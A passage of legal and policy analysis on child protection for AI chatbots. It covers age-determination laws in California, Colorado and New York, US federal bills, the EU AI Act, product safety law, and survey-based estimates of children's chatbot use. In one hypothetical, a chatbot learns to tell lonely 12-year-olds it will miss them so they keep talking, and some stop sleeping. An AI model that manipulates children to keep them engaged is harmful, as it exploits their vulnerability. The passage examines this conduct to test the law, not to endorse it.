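This also makes the law more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge than the Ninth Circuit's decision on the design code might suggest. The judges in that case stressed that a company could give everyone more privacy and still publish any content it wanted. But an operator that applied Adam's Law to all its users would have to restrict what its chatbot wrote to adults. It could argue that having to choose between checking ages and accepting those restrictions burdens speech. California would probably answer that receiving an age signal from a phone is hardly a burden,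 but that answer works better for apps than for websites.

The risk assessment required by Adam's Law could face the same objection as the design code's impact assessments, because the operator has to evaluate psychological harm and describe its methods. But Adam's Law is more precise because it refers to severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological harm to "a reasonable child". This avoids some of the problems the Ninth Circuit saw in a rule that could depend on any single child's reaction.

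#### The dates

Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new protections start on 1 July. The text does not delay the duty to determine users' ages, so that duty seems to begin in January, six months before the protections it is supposed to trigger.

Adam's Law also seems to leave a gap. It removes SB 243's provisions on known minors, and the amended text doesn't delay that removal until the new provisions begin. From January to July, operators would still need a suicide protocol for all users, but California's chatbot laws would no longer require them to give break reminders to a user they knew was 12. Legislators may not have intended this, and operators could easily keep the old safeguards in the meantime.

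Operators of existing chatbots have until 1 January 2029 to complete their first independent audit, and those with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption partly addresses a complaint from the American Innovators Network that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. TechNet, an industry group, was also concerned about overlap with SB 243, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee. The repeal reduces that overlap. A wider coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce found the bill too prescriptive.

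Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm and their parents can sue over some violations.

### Why a general-purpose chatbot can be a companion

Adam's Law uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. The definition covers an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions.

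The word "capable" means that a chatbot can be covered even if its operator didn't design or advertise it as a companion. Eichen and Leong conclude that some general-purpose chatbots are likely to be covered if they can remember past interactions and meet social needs when a user prompts them to. A pupil who uses the homework chatbot for algebra might also ask it why her best friend has stopped speaking to her. If it remembers her and responds sympathetically, its provider will struggle to argue that it lacks this capability.

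If the chatbot starts every conversation afresh, the provider has a better case that the law does not cover it, since it is doubtful that such a system can sustain a relationship. A provider might remove the memory feature to stay outside the law. But a user could paste in an old conversation and continue it, and courts have not yet decided how much continuity a "relationship" needs.

The definition has some exceptions, including customer service bots, certain video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants. Adam's Law also exempts colleges that provide a chatbot only for educational use and employers that provide one only to their staff. The employers' exemption would not cover the homework chatbot, because the company advertises it to office workers but offers it to the public.

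McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have sought wording in state laws that would exempt some of their key products. One likely reason is that a single definition can determine whether a company has to check the age of all its users in a state.

### Colorado and New York

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. Many of the state laws in force protect minors only when an operator knows, or has reason to know, a user's age. Colorado and New York have joined California in requiring operators to find out users' ages.

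| Law | Chatbots covered | What the operator must do about age |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Nothing, but it has extra duties if it knows that a user is a minor |
| California, Adam's Law | Companion chatbots | Determine each user's age, or protect everyone |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Any publicly available conversational AI service | Estimate users' ages |
| New York's 2026 law | Companion chatbots | Check users' ages, with more than one method |

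According to Eichen and Leong, Colorado's age requirement covers any conversational AI service open to the public. It would cover the homework chatbot even if the provider removed the chatbot's memory or made it less friendly. Draft regulations published by Colorado's attorney general in August 2026 suggest that largely the same age estimation methods will meet both Colorado's and California's requirements.

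Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that at least one of a provider's age checks must work without government ID, and that providers must delete the age data afterwards. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation.

California's law relies heavily on risk assessments, audits and parental controls, while New York's bans companion chatbots from using twelve types of "unsafe" feature with minors. For example, a chatbot may not suggest that it is a real person with emotions or opinions, flatter a child, or encourage secrecy, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Common Sense Media's founder, Jim Steyer, called New York's law the strongest of its kind in the country.

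Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of the categories are broad or undefined, and that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A tutor that tells a pupil her essay is excellent may be flattering her or giving fair feedback. The Ninth Circuit found a similar problem in California's rule on "materially detrimental" uses of data. A company could raise the same objection to New York's prohibitions without disputing who counts as a child or whether it should check ages.

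The broader case against these laws is that states are copying measures from social media without enough evidence that they work. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, advises against age verification and recommends transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. But parental controls only help if the service knows, or a parent tells it, that an account belongs to a child, so they are least likely to protect children whose parents don't know they use a chatbot.

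### What Congress might change

The House of Representatives passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026. It would require online platforms to have reasonable policies against certain harms to children and introduce new parental controls for chatbots and other services. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that platforms would have to protect users they "know" are minors.

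Adam's Law could remain in force alongside a federal knowledge test. The House compromise lets states keep stricter rules, and Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated it, called the bill "a floor, not the ceiling". California could require a chatbot operator to determine users' ages even if federal law did not.

Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that the bill's knowledge test would push platforms towards age checks anyway, because to avoid liability they would have to collect information about age before anyone sued them. This seems to contradict the usual complaint about COPPA, that a knowledge test encourages companies not to look. Which effect is stronger depends on how a court decides what a company "knows". If only actual knowledge counts, a company benefits from not finding out users' ages. If a court can conclude that the company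 should have known, checking everyone may be the safest course. The EFF urged the Senate to reject the whole package in *The House Passed The KIDS Act* (McKinney, 2026).

On 5 August, a Senate committee advanced the chamber's version of the Kids Online Safety Act (Campbell, 2026, *Senate advances the latest Kids Online Safety Act out of committee*). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that it was one of four child-safety proposals, some of them dealing with chatbots, and that several senators had dismissed the House package as "toothless". Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff have also proposed the SAFE KIDS Act, a separate federal framework for children's safety on chatbots (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*).

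A broader AI bill could change the standard more. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators had drafted a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. If the final wording covered state rules on children and chatbots, it could override the age checks in California, Colorado and New York. Operators would then need to check users' ages only if Congress imposed a similar duty.

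## General-purpose models: who in the supply chain answers for the users

Legislators wrote likely-access tests with recognisable services in mind, such as a dating site or a forum about pensions. A general-purpose chatbot will discuss almost anything, so these tests cover nearly every chatbot that is open to the public. Many children also use an AI model without visiting its developer's app, because another company has built the model into a toy or a tutoring service. The law must then specify which company is responsible for these children.

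### A chatbot that matches the whole list

Ofcom's guidance on the Online Safety Act lists eight kinds of content that appeal to children, including games, creative activities, health advice and help with schoolwork. The homework chatbot matches all eight, while a specialist website might match one or two, because the chatbot can explain the offside rule, write a song, suggest what to say to an angry friend and summarise an election. Ofcom also treats a fast-growing user base as a sign that more children may be joining, and many chatbots have grown very fast.

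The provider of a general-purpose chatbot can't argue, as the retirement forum's provider could, that its subject is unlikely to attract children, because a chatbot that discusses remortgaging will also write a poem about a hamster. Research showing that children use one popular chatbot also counts as evidence that they are likely to use similar ones.

The test therefore gives the same result for almost every open chatbot, so it does little to help a regulator decide which ones to examine first. It can still separate out chatbots with restricted access or a restricted subject. A law firm's research assistant behind a staff login has no child users, and a pension fund's help-desk bot that answers only pension questions has very few. But the company that built the service sets these restrictions, whatever model the service runs on.

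Supporters of a wide test can reply that services are sorted later, when their duties are set, because the Children's code, the Online Safety Act and Article 28(1) of the Digital Services Act all require more of riskier services. Suppose one chatbot sticks to schoolwork and keeps no memory of past conversations, while another remembers its users and role-plays as a boyfriend. Children are likely to use both, but the first chatbot's provider might have little more than some paperwork to do, while the second's would have to do far more.

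This reply works well for a law whose duties actually vary with risk, but a chatbot's breadth also makes its risks harder to assess. The owner of a sewing website can list most of what might go wrong on it, while a chatbot's provider has to consider dieting, self-harm, gambling and much else, because a child might ask about any of them. General-purpose chatbots may therefore end up grouped together again, this time among the riskier services.

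Some laws also impose nearly the same duties on every product they cover. Under California's Adam's Law, the default limit of two hours a day is the same for a homework helper as for a romantic companion, if both meet the definition of a companion chatbot. When duties are fixed like this, the law's effect depends almost entirely on who it covers.

### One model, four routes to a child

Suppose the company behind the homework chatbot developed the model itself, sells other firms access to it, and later releases a version that anyone can download. A child could then reach the model in four ways.

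| Route to the child | Who can see the users | Who has duties under child-protection laws | Who has duties under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own chatbot | The developer | The developer | The developer, for the model and the chatbot |
| A paid programming interface | The business customer; the developer sees the customer and possibly the text | Mainly the customer, for the service it offers | The developer for the model, the customer for the system it builds |
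| Another firm's toy or tutoring app | The firm, although it may know only the parent | The firm | The firm for the toy or app, the developer for the model |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the model | Anyone who offers a service with it | The developer, with fewer duties, and any firm that builds a system on it |

#### The developer's own chatbot

Responsibility is easy to assign when one company holds the accounts and logs and can change both the chatbot's filters and the model itself. Any of the four kinds of trigger can apply to that company, including a user-count threshold, which the European Commission used to designate ChatGPT. However, the Online Safety Act leaves out chatbots that neither search the web nor let users share content.

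#### The programming interface

A programming interface lets another company's software send prompts to the model and receive its replies. The model's developer knows which customer is paying for access. The prompts pass through its servers, so it may technically be able to read "I'm in Year 6", but it usually cannot tell whether a pupil typed this or a teacher was testing the product. The customer holds the users' accounts. In California, the age signal from a phone also goes to the app's developer, who may or may not pass it on to the model's developer.

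A likely-access test depends on who uses a service. The interface's users are mostly programmers and businesses, perhaps including a few 16-year-olds. If a customer builds an app on the interface and thousands of pupils use it, they are the app's users, so the test applies to the customer. A knowledge test is even less likely to affect the developer. If the customer says when applying for access that it is building something for eight-year-olds, the developer knows that children will be involved, but under COPPA actual knowledge has to be about a particular child.

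#### The toy and the tutoring app

An intended-audience test works well for a talking bear, which is clearly for children, and the firm that sells it knows this. But the firm may know very little about the individual child, because a parent sets up the account for the five-year-old who talks to the bear.

The toy firm chooses the model, writes its instructions and can block certain subjects, but it normally can't retrain a model that belongs to someone else. If the developer replaces the model with a newer version, the bear may start to behave differently. The firm knows that children use the bear, but the developer has the most control over how the model responds to them.

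The developer should arguably have some duties towards these children, because one improvement to the model could protect children in hundreds of products, and a small toy firm may have nobody who can test a model properly. But the same model might also serve a hospital and a crime novelist, and it would be little use to either if it treated every user as a child. A sensible compromise would be for the developer to test how the model responds to children and offer a suitable setting, and for the toy firm to switch it on.

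The EU AI Act contains part of this compromise. Article 53(1)(b) requires developers of general-purpose models to give firms that build on those models enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant to perform, its acceptable use policy and the origin of its training data. The list does not include tests with children or a recommended minimum age, though a developer could reasonably treat unsuitability for young children as a "limitation" it has to disclose.

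#### The downloadable model

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. People can then run the model on their own computers. The developer can count downloads, but a single download might sit unused or serve a million people.

If a firm builds a public chatbot on an open-weight model, child-protection laws treat it like any other firm that offers a chatbot. But if a 15-year-old runs the model on her own laptop, no company is providing her with a service, so a test based on children's likely access applies to no one. She may also be using a version from which a stranger has removed the safeguards. The developer can realistically protect her only before releasing the model.

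Under Article 53(2) of the AI Act, developers who release models openly do not have to supply the documentation for other firms, unless the model presents "systemic risk". The exemption requires a free and open-source licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model, so not every downloadable model will qualify. A toy firm that picks an exempt model may save money but have less information about it.

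If the product counts as high-risk under the Act, Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between its provider and the supplier of the model. The article exempts most open-source components, but not general-purpose models. A small firm that downloaded a model and has had no other contact with its developer seems unlikely to get such an agreement.

### What the provider intended

The AI Act starts from an AI system's purpose, whereas a likely-access test starts from its users. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, entering into force on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, promotional and sales materials, and technical documentation.

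A system's intended purpose largely decides whether it is high-risk, the category with the heaviest duties. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which in education are deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. Helping children with homework isn't on the list, no matter how many children use a system that way.

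This produces some results that would look strange under a likely-access test. The homework chatbot could have 100,000 child users without being high-risk, while a system that marks adult students' exams would probably qualify. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include personalised learning assistants and grading systems whose marks count towards a final evaluation. A tutoring app that a school uses to steer its pupils' learning is therefore likely to be high-risk. If a parent buys the same app for home use, its provider has a better argument that the rule doesn't apply, because Annex III refers to learning in educational institutions.

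General-purpose systems fit this approach awkwardly because their providers intend them for nearly everything. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that companies often ask whether tools such as ChatGPT are automatically high-risk, since somebody could use them for a purpose in Annex III. One answer, it explains, is that the user defines the intended purpose by choosing the specific use.

In 2026 the European Commission consulted on draft guidelines about high-risk systems. The law firm DLA Piper thinks the draft largely confirms this answer, but in effect presumes that a broadly marketed system has high-risk purposes unless the provider clearly excludes them in all of its materials. Freshfields emphasises that a line in the terms of service is not enough. The guidelines will not be binding, but national authorities are expected to follow them, according to Addleshaw Goddard.

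The Commission's approach resembles the ICO's refusal to accept an over-18s label at face value, but an AI company can still avoid the high-risk category by changing what it says about its product. Suppose the homework chatbot's terms prohibit marking exams, but an advertisement shows a teacher using it to mark them. The advertisement counts against the company. If the company withdraws it and repeats the prohibition in all its materials, it has a good argument that the chatbot is not high-risk, even if teachers keep using it for marking. Under a likely-access test, the company would have to change who uses the service, or at least who can access it.

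### Where children appear in the AI Act

The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. An example is a 14-year-old who ticks a box to say she is 18. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must evaluate the risks of such misuse as well as those of normal use.

But foreseeable misuse only widens the risk assessment for systems already classified as high-risk. It does not determine whether a system is high-risk. Even if the homework chatbot's provider can predict with near certainty that children will use it, Article 9 requires nothing of the provider unless the chatbot is high-risk.

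Article 9(9) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to consider whether, "in view of its intended purpose", the system is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18. This includes children whom the system affects but who do not use it. If only teachers use an exam-marking system, its mistakes still harm their pupils. A likely-access test could easily miss those pupils, so the AI Act protects children better in this respect. Because Article 9(9) refers to the intended purpose, it is weaker for children the provider never planned for. The rule on foreseeable misuse may cover them.

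None of this applies yet. The 2026 amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys.

#### When is a talking toy high-risk?

An AI system in a toy is high-risk only if the toy needs a safety assessment by an outside body and the system is either a safety component of the toy or the regulated product itself. The 2026 amendments clarified that AI used solely for purposes such as user assistance or convenience, with no bearing on safety, is not a safety component. But AI is a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

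The amended text leaves unclear whether a harmful answer from a working model is a "malfunction", which may be the most important question for a conversational toy. The maker of the talking bear could argue that telling stories has nothing to do with safety. If a regulator answered that a bear that tells a child to climb out of a window has failed dangerously, the maker could say that the model was working normally and merely gave bad advice.

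The bear raises a smaller problem under Article 50, which requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with AI. Providers are exempt if this would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person, a standard few five-year-olds meet. The exemption also depends on the context of use, so a regulator has some room to consider who actually plays with the toy.

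#### The ban on exploiting children's vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) has applied to all AI systems since February 2025, including open-source systems and those that are not high-risk. It prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to their age with the objective or effect of materially distorting their behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

The rule can apply even if the provider isn't aiming at children. Suppose the homework chatbot learns that lonely 12-year-olds keep talking if it says it will miss them, and some of them stop sleeping. The provider could not defend itself just by showing that it advertised only to office workers, because the effect on the children is enough. The provider could still argue that "exploits" implies taking advantage of something it knew about. The reference to effects weakens that argument but may not defeat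 it.

This ban on a serious abuse is about as close as the Act comes to protecting children because they actually use a system. But it does not require the provider to find out whether children use its system, and its threshold of "significant harm" leaves out much of what the Children's code covers, such as tracking a child's location by default.

A newer ban moves further away from intended purpose. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Under Article 5(1a), a system is covered if it lacks adequate safeguards and its design or capabilities make such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes. The safeguards must also correct misuse that the provider observes or learns of from others' reports. The provider of an image generator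 therefore can't avoid the ban by showing that it designed the system for architects. Legislators could write a similar rule for chatbots and foreseeable child users, but they have not done so.

### When somebody changes the purpose

Article 25 covers low-risk systems that someone later uses for a high-risk purpose. Suppose a school subscribes to the homework chatbot as a writing aid for staff, and a year later begins using it to mark exams. The school was a deployer, meaning it used the system in its own work. It becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties, because it changed the system's intended purpose.

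The company that made the chatbot is then no longer the provider of that particular system. It must normally help the school by supplying technical documentation, explaining known failures and giving access for testing. But it doesn't have to if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its chatbot into a high-risk system. The same exclusion also keeps the company out of the high-risk category.

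It makes sense to hold the school responsible because only the school made the decision, and the company may not even know about it. But the school will probably understand the model much less well than the company, and it could lose the company's help just when it needs it. The rule may work mainly as a deterrent, since a head teacher who understood it would look for a product designed and tested for marking exams.

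Unlike the school, the toy firm builds its own product on the model, so it is a "downstream provider" from the start, without having to change anyone else's intended purpose.

Children cannot shift duties in this way by using the homework chatbot at home. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities, and private homework is not a high-risk use. Even if half a million schoolchildren started using an office tool for homework, nobody's duties under Article 25 would change, but that change in audience could be enough to bring the provider within the scope of the Children's code.

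### Reach and user numbers in Annex XIII

Actual use matters more in the Act's rules on general-purpose models. All developers of these models have some basic duties, with exemptions for open releases. Developers whose models present "systemic risk" must also test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The Commission can also designate a model below that level by applying the criteria in Annex XIII. Most of them concern the model itself, such as its size, training data and test results. Two concern its reach:

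- whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the Act presumes if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
- the number of registered end-users, for which the Act sets no figure.

The recital that explains these criteria, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for an "overall assessment". Passing 10,000 business users would therefore establish a model's reach but would not by itself make it a systemic-risk model. User numbers probably matter most for a model that is popular but not especially advanced, perhaps a small one cheap enough to put in millions of toys.

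These criteria, like the 45 million threshold in the Digital Services Act, count users regardless of age. They also fit the supply chain poorly. If a developer has 12,000 business customers in the EU and one of them has sold two million talking bears, that toy firm counts as one business user. Any children who register do so with the toy firm, and it is unclear whether that makes them "registered end-users" of the model. Someone who downloads the weights without creating an account does not appear in either figure. Having 10,000 business users is only one way to prove reach, so the Commission could use other evidence, but it would have to get that evidence from somebody other than the developer.

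Actual use comes into the Act in a few other places. When the Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, Article 7 requires it to look at how much people have used the system or are likely to, and whether those it might harm are vulnerable because of their age. However, the Commission can only add uses in areas already listed in Annex III. Home tutoring might fit under education, but a chatbot that keeps lonely teenagers company doesn't obviously fit any of the listed areas.

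User numbers can also affect who enforces the Act. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act. It also supervises most systems whose provider developed the underlying model. The AI Office would therefore supervise the homework chatbot, while national authorities would normally supervise another firm's toy or tutoring app. If a national authority is investigating a high-risk app and cannot get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it. The AI Office has up to 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

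### Products that reach consumers anyway

EU product safety law is much closer to a likely-access test. *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), the General Product Safety Regulation, covers items intended for consumers and any item "likely, under reasonably foreseeable conditions, to be used by consumers", even if its maker intended it for somebody else. A consumer is anyone acting outside their trade or profession.

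The European Union explains in a recital that products designed only for professionals sometimes migrate to the consumer market, where they could endanger ordinary people. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) give the example of building products sold in DIY shops. Labelling a power saw "for trade use only" does not make it safer for a customer who has never used one.

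The Commission considers apps and software to be products, and specifically mentions chatbots. It also says the regulation covers the safety risks of low-risk AI products. On this view, the homework chatbot would be in scope even if its provider had sold it only to companies, provided consumers were likely to end up using it.

At the next stage, the manufacturer assesses whether the product is safe. It must consider who uses the product and the risks to vulnerable consumers such as children. It must also consider whether the product's appearance or other characteristics make children likely to use it, even though it was not designed for them. This second factor applies more clearly to a lighter shaped like a cartoon character than to a plain text box, but the first applies to both. The Commission counts mental health as part of safety, and says that a product's design and foreseeable use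 should not cause depression, anxiety or poor sleep.

The regulation's scope depends on consumers in general, with no equivalent of the UK's "significant number of children", so a manufacturer doesn't have to count its child users to find out whether it is in scope. It must analyse the risks before putting the product on the market and keep the documentation for ten years. This approach suits general-purpose chatbots quite well, because nearly all of those open to the public would be in scope without the scope test having to identify which ones matter to children.

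The regulation also deals more directly with products that depend on another company's model. The company that markets a product under its own name counts as the manufacturer, and it must consider "non-embedded items" that determine or change how the product works. A model that runs in a data centre and generates an app's text seems to fit this description. The maker of a tutoring app would therefore have to assess how the model affects the app's safety, even though another company controls the model. For the talking bear, toy safety law applies first, and the general regulation covers the remaining risks.

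A free product can also be covered if a company supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. This could include downloadable weights, though the argument for covering them would be stronger if they came with a simple desktop app than if only a programmer could use them.

Product safety law protects children's health and safety, so it would not prevent a chatbot from building an advertising profile of a child. It also excludes services, and a provider could argue that a chatbot on a website is a service rather than a product. The Commission would presumably answer that the regulation covers products that consumers use in the course of a service, such as machines in a gym. But its guidelines have no legal force, and the Court of Justice would have the final say.

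The regulation also does not apply to risks already covered by more specific EU safety rules. It is therefore likely to matter less for high-risk AI systems than for ordinary chatbots, for which the AI Act requires no assessment of the risks to children.

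## Measuring how many children use a general-purpose chatbot

Providers of general-purpose chatbots rarely have reliable data on their users' ages, so they have to estimate how many are children from surveys, their own records, or software that guesses ages. All of these methods miss some children, and some methods also count adults as children. The errors can be large enough to change how the law treats the chatbot.

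### The latest surveys

On 24 November 2026, Ofcom announced that eight in ten UK children use AI chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) reports that Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September. In the survey, 81% of children who use the internet said they had used a chatbot in the previous six months. The adult figure was 64%, from a sample of 2,081 people in Great Britain, according to a Bengali-language report by bdnews24.com (2026). Of the children who used chatbots, 82% did so weekly and 35% daily, which works out at about 66% and 28% of all children online.

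Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the age range for the 81% as 11 to 17, but the other two reports give 8 to 17. The narrower range leaves out more than 2 million children, which changes any estimate made by multiplying the percentage by a population.

With a sample of this size, chance should move the 81% by only about two percentage points in either direction, but the wording of the question can move it much further. Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (May 2026) reported that 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds had used AI for at least one activity. You would expect this figure to be higher than the 81%, because anyone who has used a chatbot in the past six months has used AI.

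Growth during 2026 may explain part of the gap, but it seems likely that Ofcom also asked about AI in different ways. An earlier Ofcom study had already found that 79% of online 13- to 17-year-olds and 40% of 7- to 12-year-olds used generative AI, an average of nearly 60%, according to The Independent's *Young people the biggest users of generative AI, Ofcom study shows*. If the three figures were comparable, children's use would have dipped slightly and then jumped by 25 points.

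Other organisations have asked different questions. *What UK Teenagers think in 2026* (Forrest, 2026) describes a poll by the research company Survation for the BBC, and *Google survey finds UK teens use AI weekly, still trust parents* (Rojas, 2026) covers one by Google, which makes the Gemini chatbot. The online safety organisation Internet Matters studied younger children as well as teenagers for *Me Myself AI* (2025). In the US, Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed teenagers it recruited through their parents.

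| Survey | Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 2,004 UK children aged 8 to 17, August–September 2026 | Used any chatbot in the past six months | 81% of those online |
| Survation, in Forrest | 2,087 UK teenagers aged 13 to 18, July 2026 | Currently use generative AI | 60% |
| Google, in Rojas | More than 6,000 UK teenagers, published November 2026 | Use AI tools at least a couple of times a week | Two thirds |
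| Internet Matters | UK children aged 9 to 17, published July 2025 | Have used AI chatbots | Two thirds |
| Pew Research Center | 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, September–October 2025 | Use any chatbot | 64% |

The Survation figure is surprisingly low. Survation interviewed only teenagers, who use AI more than younger children do, yet the share who "currently" used generative AI was smaller than the share in Ofcom's survey who used a chatbot every week. Some teenagers may not think of the chatbot that helps with their homework as "generative AI". Survation's sample also includes 18-year-olds, who are legally adults.

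The Pew survey is over a year old, and chatbots have spread quickly since. According to EMARKETER, a market research company, Pew weighted its sample to represent teenagers who live with their parents, so it may not reflect those in care or living alone.

None of these surveys measures use across the EU. Children of the Digital Age, which advises Irish schools and parents, notes that Ofcom's figures are British and don't show how common chatbot use is in Ireland. OpenAI publishes user numbers under the Digital Services Act, but they include people of all ages, so they don't show how many users are children.

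### "Ever used" and "uses ChatGPT"

Counting everyone who has "ever used" a chatbot groups people who tried one once with people who use one every evening. In the Pew survey, 64% of American teenagers used chatbots, but only 46% did so at least once a week, according to EMARKETER's *Nearly half of teens use AI chatbots at least once a week*, and about three in ten daily.

Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12% of teenagers had ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice. This would include a boy who asked a single question about a break-up, so it does not show that 12% of teenagers rely on chatbots for support.

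Monthly use is usually the most helpful measure for a likely-access test. It leaves out children who lost interest long ago but includes those who use a chatbot only before exams. The ICO's worked cases also use monthly figures, which makes comparison easier.

A provider also needs to know how many children use its own service. According to Scientific American, 59% of all respondents in the Pew survey used ChatGPT, by far the most popular chatbot. EMARKETER reports the 59% as a share of teenagers who use chatbots. If that were right, only 38% of all teenagers would use ChatGPT (59% of the 64% who use any chatbot). A provider or regulator that relied on the wrong article would misjudge the share of teenagers who use ChatGPT by 21 percentage points.

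Google Gemini came second in the Pew survey with 23%. A smaller service could have almost no teenage users even though most teenagers use chatbots. Ofcom's 81% is therefore good evidence that chatbots appeal to children, which counts towards a "yes" under both UK tests, but it doesn't measure how many children use the homework chatbot.

### Tracking what children open

Surveys depend on what children remember and are willing to admit. Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) instead tracked 701 UK children aged 8 to 14 through software installed, with consent, on devices they used. It tracked each child for 28 days between October 2025 and March 2026, and used a similar panel, Ipsos iris, for people aged 15 and over.

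| Age group | Share of those online who visited ChatGPT in a month |
|---|---|
| 8 to 9 | 16% |
| 10 to 12 | 35% |
| 13 to 14 | 48% |
| 15 to 17 | 60% |
| Adults | 31% |

Among the 8- to 14-year-olds, 55% visited at least one standalone AI service and 33% visited ChatGPT. No other AI service reached more than 7% of them.

Tracking records visits that children forget or would rather not mention, but it also counts visits that hardly amount to use. Ofcom included any visit longer than one second, even if the child only reached a log-in page or an age check. The quarter of ChatGPT visitors who spent the least time there averaged less than a minute a month. A provider might reasonably exclude them, but about a quarter of all online 8- to 14-year-olds would still be in the count.

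Other problems make the tracked figures too low. Ofcom tracked only one device for most of the children, and it could not track Chromebooks, Amazon Fire tablets or school computers. Children who use a chatbot mostly in class would therefore be missing. Ofcom also put Gauth, an app that uses AI to answer homework questions, under education, so its ranking of AI services omits an app that reached 19% of 13- to 14-year-olds.

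Traffic data is a cruder measure. Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had 1.8 billion visits from the UK in the first eight months of 2025, about five times as many as in the same period of 2024. The average 8- to 14-year-old ChatGPT visitor in the panel visited 45 times in a month, so 45 visits could come from one child or from 45 adults. Traffic can alert a provider to rapid growth, but the provider needs another source for the number of users and their ages.

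### Turning a percentage into a number of children

To estimate how many children use a service, a provider can multiply the share of children who use it by the number of children in the population. The UK had 13.8 million people under 18 in 2021. Assuming equal numbers at every age, about 5.4 million were aged 8 to 14 and 2.3 million were aged 15 to 17. Almost all children of these ages are online, so the calculation for ChatGPT is:

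- 33% of 5.4 million = 1.8 million
- 60% of 2.3 million = 1.4 million

ChatGPT therefore had a little over 3 million monthly visitors aged 8 to 17, or about 41% of that age group.

To work out what share of ChatGPT's visitors are children, we also need the number of adults online. Ofcom gives a useful clue in its figures for YouTube, which 93% of online 8- to 17-year-olds and 94% of online adults visited in a month. Children made up 14% of those visitors. As the two groups were almost equally likely to visit, there must be about 6.1 online adults for every online child. For ChatGPT:

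child share = 41% / (41% + 6.1 × 31%) = about 18%

This estimate is rough because it combines two panels that collected data at slightly different times, and Ofcom warns that such comparisons need caution. But it is unlikely to be so far off that ChatGPT's child users are actually trivial in number or share.

The same number of children can be a small share of one service's users and a large share of another's. Suppose that 0.5% of 8- to 17-year-olds, or about 38,000 children, use the homework chatbot each month. They would make up less than 1% of its users if it had 4 million monthly UK users, and 19% if it had 200,000. Since the ICO allows a provider to look at either the total or the share, a company with 4 million users can't dismiss 38,000 children just because it also has millions of adult users.

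The number is much harder to estimate for a service that few children use. In Ofcom's panel, 1% of 8- to 14-year-olds visited the chatbot DeepSeek, or about seven of the 701 children. If only one child in a thousand used the homework chatbot, it would still have about 7,700 users aged 8 to 17, but a panel of that size would have roughly an even chance of including none of them. A provider that wants to justify a "no" therefore can't rely on such a panel finding no children who use its service.

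The provider must also choose the right percentage. Multiplying Ofcom's 81% by 7.7 million gives about 6.2 million children, but that is how many used *any* chatbot in six months, roughly double the estimate for ChatGPT in one month. Even a small percentage can represent many children. According to Children of the Digital Age, 9% of the children who used chatbots did so for company or someone to talk to, which would be more than half a million of the 6.2 million.

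### What a company's own records can show

#### Declared ages

If the homework chatbot's provider asked users for their date of birth instead of having them tick a box, it would at least learn how many said they were under 18. The true number could be much higher, because children who gave a false date would not be counted.

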